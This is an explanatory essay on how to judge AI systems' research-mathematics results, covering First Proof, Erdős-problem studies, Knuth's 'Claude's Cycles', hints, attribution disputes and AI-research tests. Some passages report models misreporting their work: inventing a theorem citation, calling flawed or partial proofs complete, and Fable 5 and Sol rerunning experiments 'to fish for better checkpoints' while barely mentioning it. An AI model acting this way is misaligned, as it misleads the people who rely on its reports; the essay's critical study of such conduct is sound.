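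First Proof also published details of the failures, which OpenAI's October figures don't include. Some systems presented their solutions as partial, while others wrongly presented theirs as complete. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the model had to prove. On problem 5, the model presented its proof as complete, but it contained an error that, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have struggled to isolate. A mathematician would need a specialist's check or a Lean proof to rely on such a manuscript safely.

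The referees put correctness first, so a pass meant that the mathematics was right or nearly right, and a journal might still have rejected the paper. On problem 2, two passing answers closely followed a published paper without citing it, down to the labels in its diagrams. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human who submitted such work would have faced a charge of plagiarism.

A third round followed in October with ten new problems, and this time the organisers deducted points for wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten correctly and GPT-6 Astra, used directly, answered seven. A system built on the Chinese model Kimi K3 answered none. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total.

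OpenAI's model went from solving five problems to solving seven in four months, while its cost fell by more than two thirds. The fall in cost is clear, but the higher score is weaker evidence of improvement because the problems were new and a difference of two out of ten could easily be chance. ProofCouncil's nine out of ten is compatible with a true success rate between 55 and almost 100 percent, which at least rules out that it usually fails on problems of this kind.

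A fixed list of problems also loses some of its value as a test once the answers are published. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that a later system called Ansatz, run without web search, scored ten out of ten on the second-round problems. But its team took the problems from First Proof's published report, which came out at the same time as the solutions. The outcome also came from the team, not First Proof's referees. Ansatz may well be that good, but reading its score in the same way as the original ones would require knowing when the underlying models' training data ended and who judged the answers.

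### From 700 problems to four new results

In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia writes a solution, checks it in ordinary language and revises it until its own verifier approves or it reaches a limit. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain that they wanted a more complete picture than public forums give, because people there tend to report only successes. They published the number of problems that remained after each stage.

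| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia tried the problem | 700 | 100% |
| It returned an answer as potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| Mathematicians could mark the answer right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| It also addressed the question Erdős had meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| It was also new, at least in part | 4 | 0.6% |

The team could have announced 63, 13 or four correct solutions, depending on where it stopped counting. Fifty of the 63 were valid mathematics but did not answer the intended question, usually because Aletheia had read an ambiguous term in a way that made the problem trivial, or because the statement on the website was faulty. A Lean proof of the wrong statement would also have passed its check.

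The last step, searching the literature, was the slowest. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts searched. By the time of the later paper it was four. The solutions were dropped because other people had found them first, in one case in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, and not because of mathematical errors. Two of the remaining four solved only part of a problem, and the team judged that none of the four was enough for a research paper.

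A user of Aletheia would also care how often its verifier approves wrong answers. The verifier approved no answer on 488 problems, which saved the mathematicians a great deal of reading. But of the 200 approved answers they could grade, 137 (more than two-thirds) were fundamentally flawed. If a company using such a system published only the answers that survived expert review, readers would not know how many the experts had rejected.

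These figures are a year old and provide little evidence about current systems. Even then, the team noted that it had a considerably stronger model by January. Its graders also worked quickly and often outside their own fields, so they may have rejected some good answers. The study remains useful as a list of the stages at which a count of results can shrink. Its own count fell by more than nine tenths between correct proofs and new theorems.

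The other Google DeepMind result, 9 successes out of 353, also shrinks when examined closely. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent that searches for proofs in Lean on every Erdős statement that volunteers had formalized in a public collection. Lean guaranteed that the proofs were correct, so nobody had to weed out flawed arguments. But the 353 statements included separate parts of the same problem, as well as weaker or stronger variants. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine resolved statements to seven problems and consider four of those unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the agent settled only a variant, and the problem itself was still open.

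The 2.5 percent figure is correct as a rate per statement, with an interval from about 1.2 to 4.8 percent. It shouldn't be quoted as the share of Erdős problems the agent solved.

### Why the same model can score 3 percent and 70 percent

Astra's 3 percent on FrontierMath Erdős is a better result than Tsoukalas and colleagues' 2.5 percent because the problems were much harder. Bloom deliberately looked for the hardest and most important ones, while the volunteers had formalized whatever they liked, including many obscure questions. The similar scores therefore don't show that AI made no progress between May and September.

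The clearest case is Astra, which resolved 2 of 68 conjectures on FrontierMath Erdős and, a few weeks later, answered 7 of 10 questions on First Proof. The intervals, 0.4 to 10 percent and 35 to 93 percent, are too far apart for chance to explain the gap. The questions were very different. Most of Bloom's conjectures had stayed open despite decades of effort, and some may need ideas that nobody has had yet. For each First Proof question, a mathematician already had a proof of at most 12 pages. First Proof also accepted ordinary prose, whereas FrontierMath Erdős required Lean code. The 9.3 percent from OpenAI's October release lies between the two scores, but it came from a different model and a third list of problems.

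Astra therefore has no single success rate at research mathematics. The First Proof figure is more relevant to a mathematician with a well-defined lemma that ought to have a short proof, and Bloom's list is more relevant to someone hoping to settle a celebrated conjecture for $300. The First Proof figure needs some care, because the organisers tend to choose questions that are hard for AI. Before the second round, they had the contributors try their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the ten questions selected. The scores in that round therefore probably understate how well a system would do on ordinary research questions.

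A random sample would avoid both kinds of hand-picking. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs (2026)* tests language models on conjectures sampled at random from recent papers, to capture mathematics "in the wild". Random sampling loses Bloom's guarantee that every problem matters, and some of the conjectures may be easy, badly stated or interesting to almost no one. But it is the only one of these designs that tests a claim such as "this model can solve a typical open conjecture".

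## Working out what produced the success

Astra scored 3 percent on one list of problems and 70 percent on another. A model's success rate can also change greatly when somebody gives it a hint, better software or a paper that contains half the answer. A proof is therefore evidence about everything that went into it, and a reader who wants to judge the model's capability has to work out what came from elsewhere.

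One way to work out what produced the success is to imagine removing each contribution and ask whether the model would still have succeeded. If a person only restarted the program after crashes, almost anyone could have done the same, and nearly all the credit belongs to the model. If the person supplied the proof's key idea, the result shows only what the model can do for someone who already has that idea.

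### Who did what in "Claude's Cycles"

In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), the computer scientist Donald Knuth gives an unusually full account of how people and a model shared the work on one problem. The problem concerns m³ points in a cube, each with three coordinates from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, going back to 0 after m − 1. The task is to find a rule that works for every m above 2 and divides all the arrows into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once.

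Knuth had been working on this for several weeks. He had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, so a general rule very probably existed. Stappers then gave the problem, in Knuth's exact words, to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier.

Claude went through 31 explorations in about an hour, most of them short programs that tested an idea. By the 25th it could find solutions for particular values of m by random search, but it had no general rule and noted that it needed "pure math". The 27th came close, with three round trips that each worked alone but conflicted at a few points. In the 30th Claude went back to a solution from the 20th and noticed that the choice of arrow in each layer of the cube depended on only one coordinate. In the 31st it turned this pattern into a rule for odd m.

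The 31 explorations count as one attempt, because Claude dropped the failed ideas itself.

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Posing the problem and solving m = 3 | Knuth |
| Finding solutions for m from 4 to 16 | Stappers, by computer |
| Giving Claude the problem and keeping it on track | Stappers |
| Finding a rule for odd m | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Testing the rule for odd m up to 101 | Stappers |
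| Proving that the rule always works | Knuth |
| Checking Knuth's proof in Lean | Kim Morrison |

Stappers had to restart Claude when it stopped on random errors, and he repeatedly reminded it to write up its progress. As Knuth describes it, this coaching concerned record-keeping, not mathematics. It may still have mattered, since the breakthrough came when Claude reread an earlier result.

A headline could easily misreport the last two rows. Claude found a rule and tried it on five values of m, and Lean checked a proof by Knuth. "Claude solves Knuth's problem, and Lean confirms it" would be a defensible headline, but it could suggest that Lean checked a proof by Claude. The rule is a real discovery, and Knuth was delighted with it, but it is not evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could write the proof.

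Knuth also found that exactly 760 rules of the same simple type work for all odd m, and Claude needed only one. The case m = 3 has 4,554 solutions, and about one in six can be extended to every odd m by someone who knows what form the rule should take. The hard part was probably finding that form, which Claude did without help.

The even values of m make a good comparison because the problem, the model and the coach were the same as for the odd values. Claude got stuck, and in the end it could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly. According to postscripts that Knuth added in early March, Ho Boon Suan used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-codex, to find a rule for even m from 8 upwards, and GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof that no human edited. So within a week of Knuth's first note, a model had written the proof for the even case, whereas Knuth had written the one for the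 odd case himself.

### What a hint is worth

In First Proof's first round, in February 2026, some of the help the model received was mathematical. OpenAI claimed correct answers to six of the ten problems. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) quotes part of the prompt for problem 6, which concerned networks: "Try using a BSS barrier type argument." BSS stands for Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, the mathematicians who developed the technique. The prompt also included a warning that the model would have to think hard about the setup and the induction.

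Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had a reason to look for weaknesses, but a hint this specific would matter no matter who pointed it out. Choosing the technique is often a large part of solving a research problem. The answer to problem 6 is evidence that the model could carry out a difficult argument of a named type, but not that it would have thought to use that type of argument without the hint.

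Tim Gowers suggests a way to measure such help in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to OpenAI's result. He and his research group in Cambridge think of a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest hint from which an expert could reconstruct it, measured in bits, or yes-or-no choices. An expert who lacks a hint of k bits can try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers's rough formula for the difficulty is 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time the expert needs with the hint. He adds that this ignores the time wasted on wrong hints.

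We can use the same reasoning to measure a hint by the number of sessions it saves. Suppose 32 techniques look equally promising for a problem, only one of them works, and a session that starts with the right one succeeds 10 percent of the time. Naming that technique gives the model five bits of information. Without the hint, a session that picks a technique at random succeeds only 0.3 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of a proof, a company would need 29 sessions with the hint and about 960 without it. These numbers are invented, and a good model wouldn't choose at random, but they show how a dozen words in a prompt can improve the chance of a proof as much as hundreds of extra sessions.

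Gowers tried the idea on the unit distance disproof. His first hint is "Look for a counterexample". This would be worth one bit to someone equally ready to prove or disprove the conjecture, but most people thought it was true, and Gowers admits he never thought of trying to disprove it. If a mathematician would naturally spend one hour in twenty on a disproof, the hint multiplies the useful time by 20 and is worth about 4.3 bits. Further hints would point the mathematician to Erdős's original grid of points and then, as Will Sawin suggested, to a sequence of ever larger number systems.

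Gowers's impression is that the whole list would be fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need a much longer one, because it brought in several ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He had at first misheard the news and believed that OpenAI's model had proved the conjecture it had in fact disproved. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn of his mistake the next morning.

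Nobody gave OpenAI's model any of these hints, so a short list means that it had less to find for itself. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that most of it went into constructing counterexamples, so the model arrived at the most valuable hint on its own.

I would also be wary of anyone who calls the proof easy in hindsight. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed. He had thought of the step that worked, but it looked forbidding and he knew that such approaches often come to nothing. Sawin explains that the most natural way of generalising Erdős's grid only reproduces Erdős's own bound, whichever number system one uses, so the calculation gives one no reason to go further.

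 Tsimerman makes the same point himself: it is always tempting to look at a finished proof and declare it obvious.

The success also came partly from the choice of question. The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the experts who wrote the companion paper had been brought together to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a particular reason to bring them together. Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, notes that mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from running through whole lists. If Wood is right, the disproof partly showed that a famous problem had not received the right kind of attention, and a model that can give that attention to every problem on a list will find more such problems.

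### Ideas from earlier papers

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* originally described them as solutions to problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company said its system had generated the mathematical arguments, while people had helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean code. It put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000.

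Specialists soon objected to the claim about progress. One result improves the best limit on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, which OpenAI presented as its own in its paper. He accused the company of disregarding other people's work and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

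A second dispute concerned groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it faithfully in a certain way, and for years nobody knew whether every group was sofic, until Astra found one that isn't. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned until he read the proof as he would read a human's. He and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. The Rényi Institute in Budapest, where Gábor Kun works, also says the proof relies crucially on Kun's earlier results and his work with Andreas Thom.

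OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly and blamed the publicity around the paper.

The facts that bear on whether OpenAI behaved properly also bear on the separate question of what the proofs show about Astra. If the whole proof had already been published, as with the Erdős problem that turned out to have a solution from 1977, Astra's success would have been evidence only that it could find or remember the proof. Here the literature contained the parts of the proof, but nobody had combined them. Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".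 The result is good evidence that Astra can combine known ideas in a new way, but much weaker evidence that it can invent the kind of idea it borrowed.

The quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen had a similar experience with a third result, Astra's proof of a theorem about quantum games. Mowshowitz quotes his reaction in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The proof starts where Yuen's 2016 paper left off, then gets past the limits of his method with techniques that specialists in other fields probably know. Yuen had spent a couple of years on the subject as a graduate student and had always meant to come back to it. Although Astra could build on his paper, the remaining work had kept the problem open for ten years.

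Missing citations make it harder to work out where the ideas in a proof came from when the author is a model rather than a person. Wood points out, in her comments on the unit distance proof, that mathematicians who see an uncited idea in a colleague's paper assume the colleague found it independently. They can't assume this about a model that has in some sense read everything. Specialists therefore have to search the literature to identify which steps are new.

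A model can also find help that the person who set the problem didn't know about. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem from Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, that only GPT-5.4 Pro had solved. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding such a paper is a useful skill in a research assistant, but it meant the problem no longer tested what its author had designed it to test.

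### One correct answer in eleven

The same evaluation offered a rare chance to compare a successful run with failed ones. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, had written a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. The answer is one large whole number, the sum of a quantity over a family of algebraic objects. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 on Tier 4 ten more times at its highest reasoning setting, and the model answered this problem correctly in one of those runs.

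In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki examined eleven attempts, all made from scratch under identical conditions. One was correct, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.2 to 41 percent. He divided the official solution into seven steps and gave each attempt up to one point per step. The ten failures averaged 2.2 points, and the successful attempt scored all seven. The scores are approximate, because he produced the analysis with Claude Code and some of its totals don't match its table.

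All eleven attempts made at least some progress on the first two steps. Nearly all of them failed at the last step, a symmetry that makes most of the calculation cancel out. Three attempts ended in numerical guesses that were 6.4 to 6.8 percent too high, and two ended in the answer zero. The other six ended in programs to compute the number, one of which was correct.

The correct answer therefore came from running code, not from an analytic derivation. A benchmark that checks only the final number gives a correct program the same credit as a derivation, so passing it doesn't by itself show that "GPT-5.4 can derive results of this kind". Still, the model had to find all seven steps to write the program, and it couldn't run the program at full size during the session, so the program wasn't a lucky guess or the result of a blind search.

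The model called its correct answer "our best guess" and added that it wasn't fully confident, and it expressed similar doubts in the ten failed attempts. A user with all eleven answers and no answer key could not have identified the right one by its tone. Looking for agreement among the answers wouldn't have helped much either, since the three guesses were close together and all wrong.

### Could an older model have done it?

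After the unit distance disproof, Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, objected to the common conclusion that a new model's proof shows it can do something its predecessors couldn't. He argues that to show the new model is the reason for the success, a company has to give the same problem to its older models and show that they fail. Without this control, the success might come from a long search through open problems, a better prompt, or a problem that was easier than anyone had thought. If an older public model can also solve it, the success is due more to someone finally trying the problem than to a new capability.

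Hoel's example was the reproduction by the mathematician Xiao Ma, who used the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Hoel read the conversation and found that Ma had given the model few hints. Ma told it that a disproof already existed, asked it for a few profound ideas and then asked it to expand on one of them. Hoel compared OpenAI's new model to Dumbo, the cartoon elephant who learns that he can fly without his magic feather. On this view, the new model's only clear gain was that nobody needed to tell it the problem was solvable.

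Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. The difference between "possible" and "easier" can be large when each attempt costs money. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with varying amounts of computing power, which is the right kind of experiment to settle this.

Anthropic's staff soon reported another reproduction. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they gave the problem to several separate copies of Claude Mythos. One copy then summarised the ideas and passed them to more copies, which worked independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, and Litt judged the resulting proof "a bit worse". The scaffold contributed to the success, but nobody can tell how much without running Mythos on its own.

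Epoch AI separated the two more clearly in a different case. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem in FrontierMath's collection of open problems, the first that any AI had solved. Epoch AI had earlier tried the same model on the collection, and it solved none of the problems. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch AI also ran three other models in a single scaffold, and each solved the problem at least some of the time. The success is therefore hard to attribute to any special quality of GPT-5.4 Pro.

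Other models also reproduced some of Astra's August results. Mowshowitz reports that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved that nonsofic groups exist, working in their ordinary chat interfaces. Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, gave Fable all ten of Astra's problems with a generic prompt and no internet access. Within a day it had solved five, not including the one about nonsofic groups, so Fable reproduced at least six of the ten. Gary Marcus said that OpenAI "didn't even have a control group". Elliot Glazer, a mathematician, took the results as a sign that Astra was not a large advance over Sol and that OpenAI had simply made a concerted effort.

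These reproductions all came after the announcement, when everyone knew that a disproof existed. OpenAI had not known this when it began. Knowing it settles whether to try to prove or disprove the conjecture, and this was Gowers's most valuable hint. Hoel replies that a user could easily automate the hint by telling a model that every open problem is already solved. That might encourage the model, but it wouldn't save much work, because the hint helps only when it is true. A user who tells a model that 500 conjectures are false will waste most of the sessions on conjectures that are true or out of reach.

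Knowing which problems to try is also a hint. Brown said OpenAI had also given Astra other major problems, which it failed to solve. If the rumoured figure of about 500 problems is right, Alpöge could skip about 490 of them, a hint worth between five and six bits in Gowers's terms.

A different bias makes the older model look worse than it is. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50 percent chance of solving each of 20 problems. The first solves about ten, and its maker announces them. If someone then tries the second model on only those ten, it will solve about five and appear half as good. Fable's score of five or six out of ten is therefore consistent with it being as good as Astra. Nobody tried Astra on a list of problems chosen because Fable had solved them.

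Mowshowitz draws a more hopeful lesson from the reproductions. He argues that if Sol and Fable can solve these problems once someone asks, we should think more of their mathematics without thinking less of Astra's. Fable's proofs support this view, because Alpöge said that Fable and Astra had found basically the same argument for only one of the five problems. When models from two companies prove the same theorem in different ways, a fluke is a poor explanation for the first success. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from Mythos, and spoke of a "serious overhang", meaning discoveries that existing models could make if someone gave them the right problems.

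Hoel and Mowshowitz are mostly answering different questions. Reproducing the result with an older model weakens the claim that the new model is better, but strengthens the claim that models of this generation have the ability. Hoel also asked why many more problems weren't being solved if older models were nearly as good. OpenAI's October release came less than five months after the unit distance disproof, but it used an unreleased model, so it doesn't show what older models would have achieved.

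A fair comparison between models has to start before anyone knows which problems are solvable. Yuen made an informal one when he tried GPT-5.5 on his quantum problem about a month before Astra's proof appeared, and it made little progress. Epoch AI made a systematic comparison with its Erdős benchmark. At least on the two conjectures that Astra solved repeatedly there, it did something that the older models probably couldn't do at the same price.

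## Judging whether success in mathematics carries over to other work

GPT-6 Astra settled problem 74 on Bloom's list in all six attempts, so luck is a very poor explanation for that result. But a perfect record on one mathematics problem, or on a hundred, doesn't show how well Astra would prepare a tax return or run a research project. An AI model's abilities don't always go together the way human abilities often do, though people tend to assume they will. Unlike a human mathematician, a model that can settle an Erdős conjecture may fail to count the coffee mugs in a picture.

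### The same model with and without a checker

If a model succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts to prove a certain kind of theorem, and in 1 percent of its attempts to write a plan to rescue a failing company, a user who runs 300 independent attempts at each task will get about three successful proofs and about three successful plans.

Lean rejects the failed proofs, so the user has a 95 percent chance of ending up with a proof and knows which output it is. The failures only use up computing time. No program can separate the good rescue plans from the bad ones. The 300 plans probably include a few good ones, but a user who picks one at random has a 1 percent chance of choosing well, the same as after a single attempt. Although the model's pass@300 is 95 percent for both jobs, that figure doesn't help a user who needs a good plan.

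Much work falls between these two cases, because a person can judge an output but sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 percent of good plans and 5 percent of bad ones.

| Checker | What the user has after 300 attempts | Chance that a chosen output is good |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | At least one proof 95% of the time, otherwise nothing | Practically 100% |
| The reviewer | About 3 good and 15 bad plans, all approved | 15% |
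| None | 300 unsorted plans | 1% |

The reviewer rarely makes a mistake on any one plan, but there are so many bad plans that most of the approved ones are bad. For nine in ten approved plans to be good, the reviewer could let through only about one bad plan in 1,000. If a better model produced good plans half the time, the same reviewer's approvals would be right 95 percent of the time. So unless the checker is very strict, a model's usefulness depends largely on how often a single attempt succeeds.

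Reviewing also takes time. At a 1 percent success rate, a reviewer has to read 100 plans on average to reach the first good one. If each plan takes an hour to review, it may be quicker to write one without the model.

A vote among the attempts can sometimes replace a checker. If the right answer is a number and the wrong answers are all different, the right one will usually be the most common, even at a success rate of 1 percent. But voting fails when the errors cluster, as they did in Naskręcki's experiment, where three attempts ended in nearly the same wrong number. Voting also fails for rescue plans, because no two will be identical.

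Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which relies on automatic checks that are easy to arrange for mathematics and programming but hard for business strategy. A model may therefore have a higher success rate per attempt in mathematics than in equally difficult work elsewhere, and its users can also use a checker to discard the failures. Both advantages shrink or disappear in work that no program can check.

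### How closely abilities go together

The evidence that success in mathematics indicates wider ability comes mostly from benchmark scores. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

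These are strong correlations. If scores followed a bell curve, the better of two models on one benchmark would also be better on the other about 75 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.68, and about 80 percent of the time at 0.79. Predicting results in a different category is therefore only slightly less reliable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement to merge many benchmarks into a single scale. Its median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46. High correlations are expected because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

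Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They look for a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. In people it typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90 percent among 19 AI models on five benchmarks, and cites a study of 591 models in which it accounted for 66 percent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of tests, reports about half. Studies also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one that found a single general factor with another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

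All this is good evidence that a model with a high success rate in mathematics will be better than most other models at many other tasks. It is much weaker evidence about a model known only for one proof, because the correlations are between average scores on whole tests, in which every failure counts. If a proof was picked from an unknown number of attempts, the model's average could be high or low, and the correlations can't be used to work out which.

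The correlations are also due in large part to models improving over time. Among children aged 3 to 12, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both grow with age, although neither causes the other. Later AI models are likewise better at nearly everything, and Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Krakauer tried to reduce this effect by looking at shorter periods. The general factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four from late 2024 onwards, when models trained for long reasoning appeared. The drop may be real, but four models are far too few to establish it, since even random scores for four models would often produce a factor that large.

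Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One deep ability may underlie all the scores, so that improving it improves everything. Or there may be many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. A breakthrough in mathematics would be a sign of progress everywhere under the first explanation, but under the second, a company could spend a year on mathematics and improve little besides its model's proofs.

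The benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation, but Epoch AI found a hint of the second. After it removed the general factor, a smaller pattern separated models good at acting as agents from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agent end were all versions of Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had focused on agents that write software, and this had not made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. The smaller pattern was only borderline significant and describes models from 2025 or earlier.

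Even a perfect correlation would show only which model is better, not whether it is good enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath's Tier 4. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 professional tax assignments, Astra passed 4.8 percent of attempts, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 percent. An attempt passes only if it satisfies 95 percent of the marking scheme, so many of the failures may have been useful drafts. But the mathematics score would badly mislead a client who wants a finished tax return.

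In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index.

### Asking models to do original research

AI research is a useful comparison with mathematics because it is also difficult, technical and full of calculation, but a program can check only parts of it. A program can measure whether a new training method raises a score, but it can't determine whether the question was worth asking or whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

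*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method. For comparison, Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

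Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, or 35 percent by a more generous count, but its method also slowed training considerably and seems to have come from earlier work that Sol had been exposed to. Fable 5, the model behind the Jacobian counterexample, achieved no improvement. The Decoder had reported that Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath's Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent.

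Both models also tried to make their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Scores vary by chance, so if identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 will beat their average by nearly 1.9 points, even when the method has no effect. Keeping the best of many attempts therefore produces false discoveries when the measurement is noisy. It is harmless when Lean checks the attempts, because repeated tries don't make a false proof true. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out, so people had to check everything.

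Newer models had an easier task, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original, so implementing the idea was itself difficult.

This test deserves the same scrutiny as a successful proof. It covers only one invention, and failing to match it is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed over many. The human result, SDPO, was also published because it worked, and a typical research team with 3,000 hours of computing would often produce nothing comparable. The test is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a strong new method on demand, but it doesn't show how they compare with an average researcher.

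In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave less well-defined work to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Its tasks were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The two papers' authors then graded what it wrote.

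They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had thought it could not do this. Its judgement was much worse. In both runs it abandoned its most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, based on small tests, then spent days refining a negative result. It left more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

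A second copy of the model served as a rough checker, reviewing the agent's drafts for about fifteen rounds without accepting one. When Lean rejects a proof, it identifies the step that fails, whereas the reviewer's objections, though often sound, called for a new approach. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues also note that, because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

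Acceptance at a conference is a less reliable test than checking a proof in Lean. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted, and it can leave the rejections unmentioned. Submitting 20 wrong proofs to Lean would not help the company in this way, because Lean would reject them all.

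Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some team members were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw much the same failures. They could not test Fable 5, and report that Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test. If so, the contrast between that score and the model's mathematics is partly a result of Anthropic's decision.

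OpenAI takes a more optimistic view of research under supervision. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw, because the person directing the intern supplies the judgement that their agent lacked.

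AI agents' success rates vary widely even within AI research. According to OpenAI's figures from November, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. If success at one kind of AI research predicts success at another this poorly, proving a theorem is unlikely to predict success at any of them well. OpenAI also rates abilities separately in its safety assessments. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement.

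### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

Models can also fail at work far easier than research. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

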